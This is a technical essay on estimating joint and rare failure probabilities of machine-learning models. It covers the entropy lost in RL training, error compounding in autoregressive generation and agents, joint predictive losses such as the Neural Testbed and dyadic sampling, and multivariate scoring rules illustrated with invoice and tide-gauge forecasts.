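Many current language models are further trained by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. The reward replaces the likelihood as the objective and is generally not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the invoice monitor earns a reward of 1 for listing exactly the right errors among two fields, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is the sum of q(y) × p(y) over the four possible lists. This is highest when the monitor always gives the most common list, "no errors",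 which is right 83.25% of the time. The monitor then assigns zero probability to a joint failure.

Developers can keep the monitor from reaching this extreme by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model or for low entropy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that such methods can make training unstable or limit the gain in reward. It also lists several competing explanations for the loss of entropy in language models, from the details of the training algorithm to the architecture.

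The loss of diversity is well documented. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during reinforcement learning and that outputs became more alike in meaning and style. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies that measured a similar decline with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One minus pass@k is the chance that all k attempts fail, so the lost diversity appears directly as a higher joint failure probability.

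Reinforcement learning can also worsen calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, a common algorithm, it gave higher probabilities to its own responses, but the difference in probability between correct and incorrect responses shrank. The model's confidence was therefore a worse guide to which responses had failed. The result covers one algorithm and one small model in detail, so it does not establish how much calibration a current frontier model loses.

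### One string and all the ways of failing

Even a perfect model gives a probability for one string at a time, while a failure is usually a set of strings. Its probability is the sum over all of them:

P(failure | x) = sum of p(y | x) over every failing output y.

The most likely string can be a poor guide to this sum. Suppose a model has a thousand ways of phrasing the right answer, each with probability 0.09%, and one wrong answer with probability 10%. The wrong answer is the most likely string, yet the model is right 90% of the time. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities than shorter ones because they contain more tokens.

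The invoice monitor has ten fields, which give only 1,024 possible strings of right and wrong, so a developer can score them all. The probability of at least one error is one minus the probability that every field is right, so it requires scoring only one string. To find the probability that two particular fields are both wrong, the developer sums over 256 strings if those fields come last, but multiplies just two conditional probabilities if they come first. Summing over every possible string is infeasible for free text, because a 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can take about 10⁹⁴ forms.

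The alternative is to sample outputs and count the failures. This requires a reliable way to recognise a failure and, when failures are rare, many samples. Estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes around a million samples.

The count approximates the model's prediction when the strings are forecasts, like the monitor's lists of errors, and that prediction may be wrong. When the strings are the model's own work, the count directly measures how often the model fails on that input. This measurement is valid even if the model's probabilities don't match real-world frequencies, provided the samples use the same settings as the deployed system.

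### Does success fall as (1 − e)ⁿ?

The calculation that only 37% of 100-token texts are free of errors is an example of a formula from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per token. His slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is about two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the system cannot recover from them.

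Independence matters a great deal. Take tasks of 100 steps with an average error rate of 1% per step, and count a task as successful only if it contains no errors. The success rate can then be anything from 0% to 99%:

| How the errors fall | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|
| Exactly one error in every task | 0% |
| Independently, 1% at each step | 37% |
| 0.2% per step until the first error, about 9% per step afterwards | 82% |
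| All in a tenth of the tasks, at 10% per step | 90% |
| In one task out of 100, at every step | 99% |

The third row describes a system in which one mistake leads to others. The fourth describes a mixture of easy and hard tasks, where task difficulty is a common cause of errors. As with the invoices, both have more error-free cases than they would if errors were independent.

The chain rule gives a correct version of the formula. Let hₜ be the hazard, the chance of an error at step t given that all earlier steps were right. The probability of a run without errors is exactly

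(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

The mistake is to replace these hazards with the average error rate, which also includes the steps after a first error. In the third row the hazard is always 0.2%, so the probability of 100 correct steps is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. What happens after the first error doesn't affect this figure, though it matters for tasks that tolerate some errors. In the fourth row the hazard starts at 1% but falls to about 0.13% after 20 correct steps, because most of the hard tasks have already had an error by then.

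*Beyond Exponential Decay* changes LeCun's formula in another way, by giving a small group of "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, a higher error rate than the rest. It assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, so the probability that the whole sequence is correct would fall more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. The modified formula still multiplies the success rates as if errors were independent, and the paper does not fit it to data.

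### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The most direct evidence on dependence between steps comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn named one word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake did not count again.

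Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the longer text or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, and it dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose.

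The researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so harder problems cannot explain the result. They call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training a model to produce the most likely continuation of its context, which may be another wrong answer if the context already contains many. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, performed almost perfectly after a long correct history but still made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

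Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that they work out each turn afresh, and their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. In the other models, removing the earlier turns from the text reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their own answers did not eliminate it. The finding therefore applies to particular models and ways of using them, and does not follow from the autoregressive loss alone.

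Records of real agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools) suggest the same but are harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Failed edits are more common on hard problems, so difficulty may explain part of this difference. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) proposes measuring the dependence as the error rate after an incorrect step divided by the error rate after a correct one. Task difficulty can also raise this ratio, so the study uses a language model as well to judge whether each error is new or follows from an earlier one.

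Two other studies attribute sudden drops in accuracy on long repetitive tasks to errors that build up together. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found drops at lengths of roughly 10 to 300 steps, far below the models' context limits, and describes them with a model from physics in which an error at one position makes errors at all the others more likely. This influence runs in both directions, whereas in real generation only earlier tokens can affect later ones. *A model of errors in transformers* instead attributes the errors to small inaccuracies in attention that accumulate until they cross a threshold. Its two-parameter formula fitted the results well in most of its tests on Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1.

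Agents also recover from some mistakes, contrary to LeCun's second assumption. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of the runs that reached a correct answer contained at least one error. A calculation that treats every error as fatal would count these runs as failures.

### What success curves can reveal

The same question can be studied on longer tasks without step-by-step labels. The research organisation METR records how often agents complete tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted the results fairly well. This model is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

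The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% success rate occurs at about 0.32 times the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. After Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, Ord dropped the constant-hazard assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and concluded that the hazard falls during a task.

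Ord's first paper already mentioned another explanation in a footnote. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the combined hazard falls, even if the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with both this explanation and a hazard that rises within each task.

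Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these cases. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Then two runs of a given length both succeed as often as a single run of twice that length. The single run with the same success rate is more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises. This comparison doesn't require knowing how hard each task is, because both runs share the same difficulty.

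Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, they pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that runs are independent once the task is known and that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length. The data cannot confirm either assumption. The test also cannot distinguish a hazard that rises within a task from longer tasks being harder for AI than their human working time suggests. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao reports having checked the proofs. To settle the direction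 of the hazard, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

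## Predictions for several inputs at once

An autoregressive loss scores each sequence separately, so it does not reward a model for representing how its errors on different inputs are related. A model can make good predictions for each invoice and still badly misestimate the chance that a whole batch of them goes wrong.

Suppose the invoice monitor meets a new supplier. One supplier in ten uses the odd layout on everything it sends, and the monitor cannot see the layout. Let r be this supplier's error rate for a particular field, which is 0.55 with the odd layout and 0.05 otherwise. Given r, errors on different invoices are independent, so

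P(field wrong on both of two invoices) = average of r² = (average of r)² + variance of r.

The first term is the product of the marginals, 0.01. The second is 0.0225, so the total is 0.0325, or 3.25%. The variance measures the monitor's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more data could reduce. Checking a few invoices from the supplier would remove most of it.

A single network with fixed weights leaves out the second term if it receives one invoice at a time. It gives 0.10 for each of the two invoices, regardless of what happened on the first, so the only joint distribution these numbers define is their product.

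### Two coins with the same forecast

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability.

| Event | Fair coin | Two-headed or two-tailed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 50% | 50% |
| Heads on two tosses in a row | 25% | 50% |
| Heads on ten tosses in a row | about 0.1% | 50% |
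| Heads on the second toss, after heads on the first | 50% | 100% |

No amount of data will make the next toss of the fair coin more predictable. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. One toss of the other coin removes all uncertainty about it. A reader can't tell from a 50% forecast for a single toss which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

The difference affects decisions. Suppose a player has 100 tosses, may choose either coin each time, and wants as many heads as possible. Tossing only the fair coin gives 50 heads on average. A player can instead start with the other coin, keep it if the first toss is heads, and switch to the fair coin if it is tails. This gives 100 heads in the first case and an average of 49.5 in the second, or about 75 overall. A player who knows only the single-toss forecasts has no reason to prefer this plan.

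### The joint log loss

Wen and colleagues define a prediction of order τ (the Greek letter tau) as a joint distribution over the labels of τ inputs. An ordinary prediction has order 1. The joint log loss of order τ is the average of

−log p(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ)

over test inputs and their labels, where p is the trained model's joint distribution. If the model multiplies separate predictions, this is just the sum of τ ordinary losses. Otherwise, the joint loss can distinguish models whose order-1 losses are identical.

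In one of their examples, a film service suggests two films to a new user, who belongs to one of two equally common types. The joint failure is that the user likes neither film. Film A pleases everyone of the first type and no one of the second, and film B does the reverse. Film C pleases one type 73% of the time and the other 50%, and film D does the reverse. C and D each please about 62% of users, compared with 50% for A and B, so they look better when judged separately. But C and D both disappoint the user about 13% of the time, while A and B almost never do. Multiplying the separate failure rates would give 15% for C and D and 25% for A and B, which ranks the pairs the wrong way round.

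Wen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for decisions that depend on τ labels. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model's joint log loss exceeds the lowest achievable by d nats, then acting on the model's prediction lowers expected reward by at most √(2d). The guarantee is loose for rare failures. An excess of 0.005 nats allows a reduction of up to 0.1, which is far larger than the probability of most failures that a set of safeguards is meant to prevent.

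### What the Neural Testbed found

The Neural Testbed is a collection of artificial classification problems with known true probabilities. Each problem starts from a small network with random weights, which gives the probability of each of two labels at every point of a plane. The researchers used this network to label between 1 and 1,000 random training points, with three levels of noise. They then trained each method on those points and tested it on new ones, one at a time and in groups of ten.

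The methods were a single network and six that produce many networks or many versions of one:

- An ordinary ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights.
- Dropout switches off random parts of a network.
- Bayes by Backprop learns a distribution for each weight.
- A hypermodel generates a network's weights from a random input.
- "Ensemble+" adds a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble.
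- Langevin sampling adds noise to training and collects many plausible networks along the way.

To get a joint prediction, the researchers multiplied each network's probabilities for the ten labels and then averaged the products over the networks. The order of these steps matters. Suppose one network gives the second coin a 100% chance of heads on each toss and another gives it 0%. Averaging first gives 50% per toss and about 0.1% for ten heads. Multiplying first gives ten heads a probability of 100% under one network and 0% under the other, which average to the correct 50%. Epistemic neural networks extend this idea by using the same random input for all the predictions.

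The losses below are in excess of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble+ | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
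| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A model that multiplies separate predictions should have about ten times as much loss on ten labels as on one. The single network did, as did three common methods for estimating uncertainty. The members of the ordinary ensemble had learned nearly the same function, so averaging over them added little dependence between labels. The last three methods had only about eight times as much loss on ten labels as on one.

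The researchers drew Ensemble+'s random functions from the same distribution as the networks that generated the labels, an advantage it would lack in practice. Its lead over the ordinary ensemble was also largest with few training points, when epistemic uncertainty is greatest. Langevin sampling did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

Osband and colleagues then had every method except Langevin sampling choose repeatedly among up to 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. A method's total reward over 50,000 rounds was closely related to its loss on ten labels but not significantly related to its loss on one.

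### Dyadic sampling

Ten random points in a plane are often close enough that one point's label is informative about another's. With more input dimensions they rarely are, so the test stops working. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, explain why using the example of a bag of coins.

Suppose a bag holds 10,000 coins, each with its own unknown probability of heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An input names a coin, and its label is the result of a toss. If a tester picks ten coins at random, all ten are different more than 99% of the time. When they are, a forecaster who treats every toss as fair and independent has exactly the right joint distribution and gets a perfect score. But this forecaster would give ten heads in a row from the same coin a probability of 1 in 1,024, when the correct probability is 1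 in 11. The paper proves that for τ random tosses from a bag of M coins, where M is much larger than τ, this mistake adds at most order τ³/M to the loss.

Testing on one coin tossed ten times has the opposite weakness. It gives a perfect score to a forecaster who believes that all the coins share a single unknown bias. Only a test with both repeated and different coins catches both mistakes:

| Forecaster | Two heads from the same coin | Heads from each of two different coins |
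|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Treats all tosses as independent | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Believes all coins share one bias | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Dyadic sampling builds such a test from pairs of inputs:

1. Draw two inputs at random.
2. Fill ten places by choosing one of the two inputs at random for each place.
3. Draw a fresh label for each place from the true distribution.
4. Calculate the model's joint probability for the ten labels and take its log loss.
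5. Repeat with many pairs and average the results.

In logistic regression, a simple classification model, a perfect forecaster and one that always answered 50% differed in loss by less than a factor of two, even on 10,000 random inputs, when the inputs had five or more dimensions. With dyadic sampling, ten inputs were enough to reach that factor. On a version of the Neural Testbed with 100 dimensions, dyadic sampling again revealed large differences between methods that seemed alike on ten random inputs.

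The researchers also tested the methods on ten real datasets, mostly small images of digits, letters and objects. After tuning, no method was significantly better than a single network on separate predictions, but the joint losses differed widely and closely followed the ranking on artificial data (a correlation of 0.94). Real test sets have only one label per image, so repeating an image repeats its label. The test on real data therefore favours models that predict that an error on an image will recur every time the image is repeated.

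These results bear on an earlier dispute. Wang, Sun and Grosse claimed in 2021 that joint log-likelihoods add little information to marginal ones in practice. Wen and colleagues disagreed because models with equally good marginals can lead to very different decisions. Both claims can be true, because a joint score on unrelated inputs adds little even when the model is badly wrong about related ones.

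Osband and colleagues describe dyadic sampling as a heuristic, and acknowledge that a model could do well on pairs but badly on larger groups. They note that other ways of choosing inputs may suit other problems. A test for joint failures needs inputs that share the suspected common cause, and a random sample may contain very few. For the invoice monitor, a tester could instead fill each batch with different invoices from two suppliers.

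### Models that see earlier answers

A language model can read several examples in one prompt, and its prediction for the next one can depend on their outcomes. If a developer trains it on sequences of checked invoices, with each sequence from a single supplier, the autoregressive loss covers the dependence between invoices as well as between fields. The model can then learn to raise its predicted probability of an error in a field from 0.10 to 0.325 after an error in the same field on the previous invoice. It cannot make this adjustment if each invoice is in a separate prompt.

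*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the extra log loss from the separate prompts. For a model that has learned the true distribution, it is again the total correlation, this time between the outcomes of different inputs. In their simulations, a model that generated outcomes one after another, each conditioned on the last, had up to 60% less regret (reward lost compared with the best choice) when choosing between two uncertain options. When it chose which examples to have labelled, it reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the labels.

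The model needs no explicit variable for the hidden cause. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its outcomes leaves their joint probability unchanged, as with repeated tosses of one coin. De Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if its outcomes were independent given some hidden cause. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) concludes that a model's next-outcome probabilities are enough to define a full Bayesian model, and that uncertainty about the hidden cause is the same as uncertainty about a long run of future outcomes.

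This argument requires the model's predictions to be exchangeable, which the training loss does not guarantee. One necessary condition is the martingale property: if a model samples further outcomes and then predicts again given those samples, its new prediction, averaged over the possible samples, must equal the old one. For the two-headed or two-tailed coin, the forecast of heads starts at 50% and becomes 100% or 0% equally often after one sampled toss, so the average stays at 50%. If the average drifts, the model's own samples are systematically shifting its prediction even though they contain no new information about the coin.

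Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin, had it continue the sequence many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted more than a standard Bayesian model's would. Most models passed with continuations of 25 tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 tosses. The models also mostly failed with numbers from a bell curve, as did the two GPT models tested on short patient records.

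All these models are old, so the results do not show how current ones would perform. The test is still useful to anyone who estimates a joint failure probability by having a language model simulate a batch of cases, because drift would make the later cases in each batch unreliable. But passing it is only weak evidence that the model represents the dependence between cases correctly. A forecaster that treats the two-headed or two-tailed coin as fair never changes its prediction, so it passes perfectly even though it gives ten heads a probability of 0.1%.

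Designers have tried to make networks exchangeable by having them ignore the order of earlier examples, but Mittal and colleagues show that this does not guarantee exchangeability. In their counterexample, the first two outcomes are independent and each is 1 with probability 2/3. The model sets the probability that the third is 0 to the average of the first two. Swapping the first two changes nothing, but the third outcome is 0 with probability 2/3 and the first with probability only 1/3, so an outcome's position still matters. In their experiments, these designs did no better than ordinary left-to-right networks within the training length and about 10% worse beyond it.

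### When separate predictions are enough

In *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022) predict each input separately because they believe most machine-learning applications call for this. They would consider a joint prediction for cases such as exam scores that depend on the results of the whole class.

Separate predictions are sufficient when the costs of errors add up. If a new supplier sends 100 invoices, the expected number with a given field wrong is 10, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. A company that pays a fixed amount to correct each error can budget for that average. But if its staff can correct at most 30 errors, it needs the joint distribution to work out the chance of exceeding that limit. The chance is about 10% if one supplier in ten uses the odd layout throughout, but less than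 one in 100 million if the errors are independent.

A user who wants only separate predictions may still need a model that represents dependence, if the model is to learn from each outcome as it arrives. The updated prediction for the second invoice, 0.325, is the joint probability 0.0325 divided by the marginal 0.10, so a model without the joint probability cannot make the update correctly. Wen and colleagues prove a general version for models that update using only their current parameters and the newest example. To keep its separate predictions within a total of ε nats of the best possible, such a model must retain in its parameters all but ε nats of the information in past data about the future labels taken together. A model that stores all its past data meets this requirement automatically. The theorem does not apply to a model that stays fixed after training. The case for joint predictions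 from such a model depends entirely on how its user's losses combine.

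## Scoring a joint forecast against outcomes

Developers usually test a probabilistic model one output at a time, and such a test gives the same result whether or not the model represents the dependence between outputs correctly. Testing the joint forecast requires different scores and, for rare failures, far more data.

### The test, step by step

Suppose the invoice monitor can produce samples for each invoice, where a sample is one possible list of right and wrong fields. A tester can check the dependence in seven steps:

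1. Choose the joint event, such as two named fields both wrong, before looking at any results.
2. Hold out cases that played no part in training. If a common cause affects whole groups, such as all the invoices from one supplier, hold out whole groups.
3. Score the forecast for each field separately.
4. Score the joint forecast on the same cases.
5. Draw many samples for each case and shuffle each field's values independently across that case's samples. This keeps every marginal probability but destroys the dependence.
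6. Score the shuffled samples and compare the result with step 4.
7. Compare the predicted rate of the joint event with the observed rate.

The shuffling must stay within the samples for one case, because mixing samples from different invoices would also discard the information the monitor had extracted from each page.

If shuffling improves the score, the model's dependence is worse than assuming independence. If shuffling makes no difference, either the model represents no useful dependence or the score is too insensitive to detect it. If shuffling worsens the score, the model's dependence is better than assuming independence but may still be wrong. For example, if two fields are both wrong 3.25% of the time, a monitor that predicts 5% would have a better log score than its shuffled copy, which predicts 1%, even though 5% is too high.

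A stricter test replaces the model's dependence with a plausible alternative. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) applies this test to CLARA, a model that predicts temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of air pressure at Korean weather stations. With the marginals held fixed, assuming independence raised the joint log loss by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station, and using one fixed set of correlations for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) raised it by 0.38 to 1.46 nats. The second comparison shows that CLARA's correlations vary usefully from case to case, which a shuffle alone could not show.

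Forecasters also reverse the shuffle, rearranging independent samples to restore dependence. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, used this method to improve the variogram score of wind and temperature forecasts by 5 to 8% and the energy score by 1 to 2%.

### Three scores for joint forecasts

Let y be the outcome, with n outputs, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. E stands for the average over those draws. The three main joint scores are penalties, so lower is better:

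- Joint log score: −log p(y₁, …, yₙ | x)
- Energy score: E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖, where ‖·‖ is straight-line distance
- Variogram score: the sum over pairs i, j of (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)², usually with p = ½ and sometimes with a weight for each pair

With a single output, the energy score becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the usual marginal score in weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no output, the CRPS is the Brier score.

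The joint log score is strictly proper, but it requires the probability of the exact outcome, and many models only produce samples. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* that the score also gives no credit for high probabilities on values close to the outcome.

The energy score needs only samples and is strictly proper too, but errors in dependence may change it very little. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier result for two variables in which mistaking a perfect correlation for none changed the score by 7%. Small ensembles (sets of sampled forecasts) also bias the usual estimate, though a "fair" version corrects for this. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) describes a local variant that scores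 each location with its neighbours. It may not be strictly proper, because two forecasts can agree within every neighbourhood but differ over long distances.

The variogram score targets dependence directly, but it is proper rather than strictly proper. It uses only the sizes of differences between outputs, so an error that shifts every output equally doesn't affect it. For two invoice fields, it compares the predicted chance that exactly one is wrong with whether exactly one was wrong. A monitor that swapped the probabilities of "both wrong" and "neither wrong" would get the same score, so testers also need a marginal score.

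The variogram score also covers only pairs. If three fair coins always show an even number of heads, every pair is independent and three heads never occur. A forecaster who assumed all three coins were independent would give three heads a probability of 1 in 8, but would get the same variogram score as a forecaster who used the correct joint distribution.

The table below compares the scores for the invoice monitor without access to the layout. The last column gives the number of invoices needed for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to have an 80% chance of showing that the correct forecast scores better.

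| Score for two named fields | Correct forecast | Forecast assuming independence | Increase | Invoices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two marginal Brier scores, added | 0.180 | 0.180 | none | no number is enough |
| Joint log score | 0.906 bits | 0.938 bits | 3.5% | about 700 |
| Energy score | 0.1615 | 0.1621 | 0.4% | about 1,400 |
| Variogram score | 0.1168 | 0.1188 | 1.7% | about 1,400 |
| Brier score for "both wrong" | 0.0314 | 0.0320 | 1.6% | about 1,500 |

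The energy score rises by a much smaller percentage than the variogram score, but both require the same number of invoices to tell the two forecasts apart. For both scores, when the marginals agree, the difference between the forecasts' scores depends only on whether exactly one field is wrong. A small percentage change therefore does not prove that a score is insensitive, because the noise in the score may also be small.

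### Counting the joint event

Average test scores hide rare joint failures, as average training losses do. The monitor that assumes independence loses only about 0.03 bits per invoice, although it understates the joint failure rate by a factor of 3.25.

A forecast with a better joint score can still be worse at predicting the event that matters. Yi and Seo also scored the probability of unusually hot and dry weather, which occurred in about 0.5% of cases. For forecasts 6 to 48 hours ahead, replacing CLARA's correlations improved the Brier score for this event by 1.4 to 4.2%, although it made the joint log score much worse. Most of CLARA's advantage in log score probably comes from its two pressure variables, which are almost perfectly correlated and have no direct bearing on whether a day is hot and dry.

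*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes versions of the energy and variogram scores that give more weight to chosen outcomes. The simplest remedy is to count how often the event occurs. If the monitor predicts that both fields are wrong on 1% of invoices and the true rate is 3.25%, about 250 invoices are usually enough to reject the prediction. Counting takes fewer cases than the scores in the table because it tests only the 1% prediction and doesn't compare it with a rival forecast.

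Errors can cancel out in an overall count, so testers should group cases by predicted probability. A monitor with access to the layout should assign a joint failure a probability of about 30% on each odd invoice and 0.25% on each normal one. If 100 of 1,000 invoices are odd, about 30 joint failures should occur among them and about two among the other 900.

For very rare events, the count may be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

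p ≈ 3/n.

Finding no joint failures in 3,000 cases rules out rates above about 0.1%. To lower that limit to 0.025%, the rate at which all ten fields are wrong, a tester needs 12,000 invoices without a joint failure. If 0.025% is the true rate, 12,000 invoices would contain three such failures on average. Multiplying the ten error rates gives a rate of one in ten billion, which would take 30 billion invoices to support.

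Measuring a joint failure rate precisely also takes many failures. The relative error of a count is about one over its square root, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 joint failures. At a rate of 3.25%, observing that many takes about 3,000 invoices.

These numbers assume that cases are independent, which is most likely to be false when there is a common cause. If the 3,000 invoices came from 30 suppliers and each supplier uses one layout throughout, the sample contains only 30 independent chances to find the odd layout, and the upper limit on the share of suppliers who use it is about 10%. Tests of weather forecasts have the same problem. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, tested models from 112 starting times, but these fell within eight one-week periods, so they put the effective sample size closer to eight.

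Extra samples from the model cannot replace outcomes, but too few samples can spoil the test. In 88% of sets of 500 samples, even a perfect monitor would produce none with all ten fields wrong. The probability estimated from such a set is zero, so the log score becomes infinite if all ten fields then are wrong.

### How often the scores detect an error

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how reliably different scores detect a flawed forecast. They built pairs of distributions that differed in one known way, such as a missing correlation. They sized each difference so that the joint log score would detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, and tried the other scores on the same task.

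When the forecast left out a positive correlation shared by all the variables, the energy score detected the error about 25% of the time and the variogram score 24%. These figures are for the best number of forecast samples, averaged over problems of different sizes. CRPS detected the error 8 or 9% of the time, little more than the false-alarm rate. The log score was reliable with 30 outcomes, but the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands to be as reliable.

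Larger errors are easier to detect. In a test based on solar power data, Marcotte and colleagues removed every correlation from a forecast with nearly 10,000 variables, and the energy score and variogram score both detected the change every time. When they added a constant to every variable, CRPS always detected the change, the energy score detected it 19% of the time, and the variogram score did no better than chance. They also found that published studies often test forecasts of thousands of variables on only five or seven time windows, which is generally too few for these scores to be reliable.

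Studies differ on which sample-based score is best. Alexander and colleagues simulated currencies, interest rates and commodity prices, and found that the variogram score with p = ½ did better overall than the energy score. They note that Ziel and Berk had ranked the energy score first in an earlier simulation. The variogram score also depends on which pairs of variables it includes. *STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts for the French Alps, calculates it only among neighbouring stations because weakly correlated pairs add mostly noise.

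### Sea level at eight tide gauges

A forecast can do well at every location and still fail as a joint forecast. Howard and Barnes (2026) report such a case in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* They trained a diffusion model, which generates a forecast by gradually removing random noise, to predict weekly sea level at eight tide gauges between Maine and Florida. The model's inputs describe recent sea level, sea temperature, winds and large-scale climate patterns.

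The model was trained on data from 1993 to 2018. Howard and Barnes tested it from 184 starting weeks in 2022 to 2025, drawing 500 joint forecasts for each lead time (2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks). Their baseline, climatology, was 500 random draws from the same calendar week in the training years. Skill is one minus the ratio of the model's score to climatology's, so a negative value means that climatology did better.

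CRPS skill was positive at all four lead times, and at every station, but variogram skill was negative at all four lead times. Energy score skill was positive at the short lead times and slightly, but not significantly, negative at 8 and 12 weeks, so it did not reveal the failure. A developer who checked only CRPS and the energy score could have concluded that the model was better than climatology at short range and no worse later.

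Most pairs of stations had negative variogram skill. The worst pair was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes suggest that the model exaggerated this correlation. Other pairs, especially in the south, had almost no skill deficit, so uniformly raising or lowering the correlations would not fix the forecast.

The shuffle test complicates this diagnosis. Shuffling reduced the model's variogram skill at every lead time, so the dependence it forecast was better than none. Shuffling also reduced the model's skill by more than it reduced the skill of the climatological draws. Since the model was already below climatology, its shuffled forecasts must have been even further below the shuffled climatological draws. Neither shuffled set contains any dependence between stations, so this difference comes from the marginals, the forecasts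 for individual stations. Errors in the marginals therefore contributed to the negative variogram skill, even though they had positive CRPS skill.

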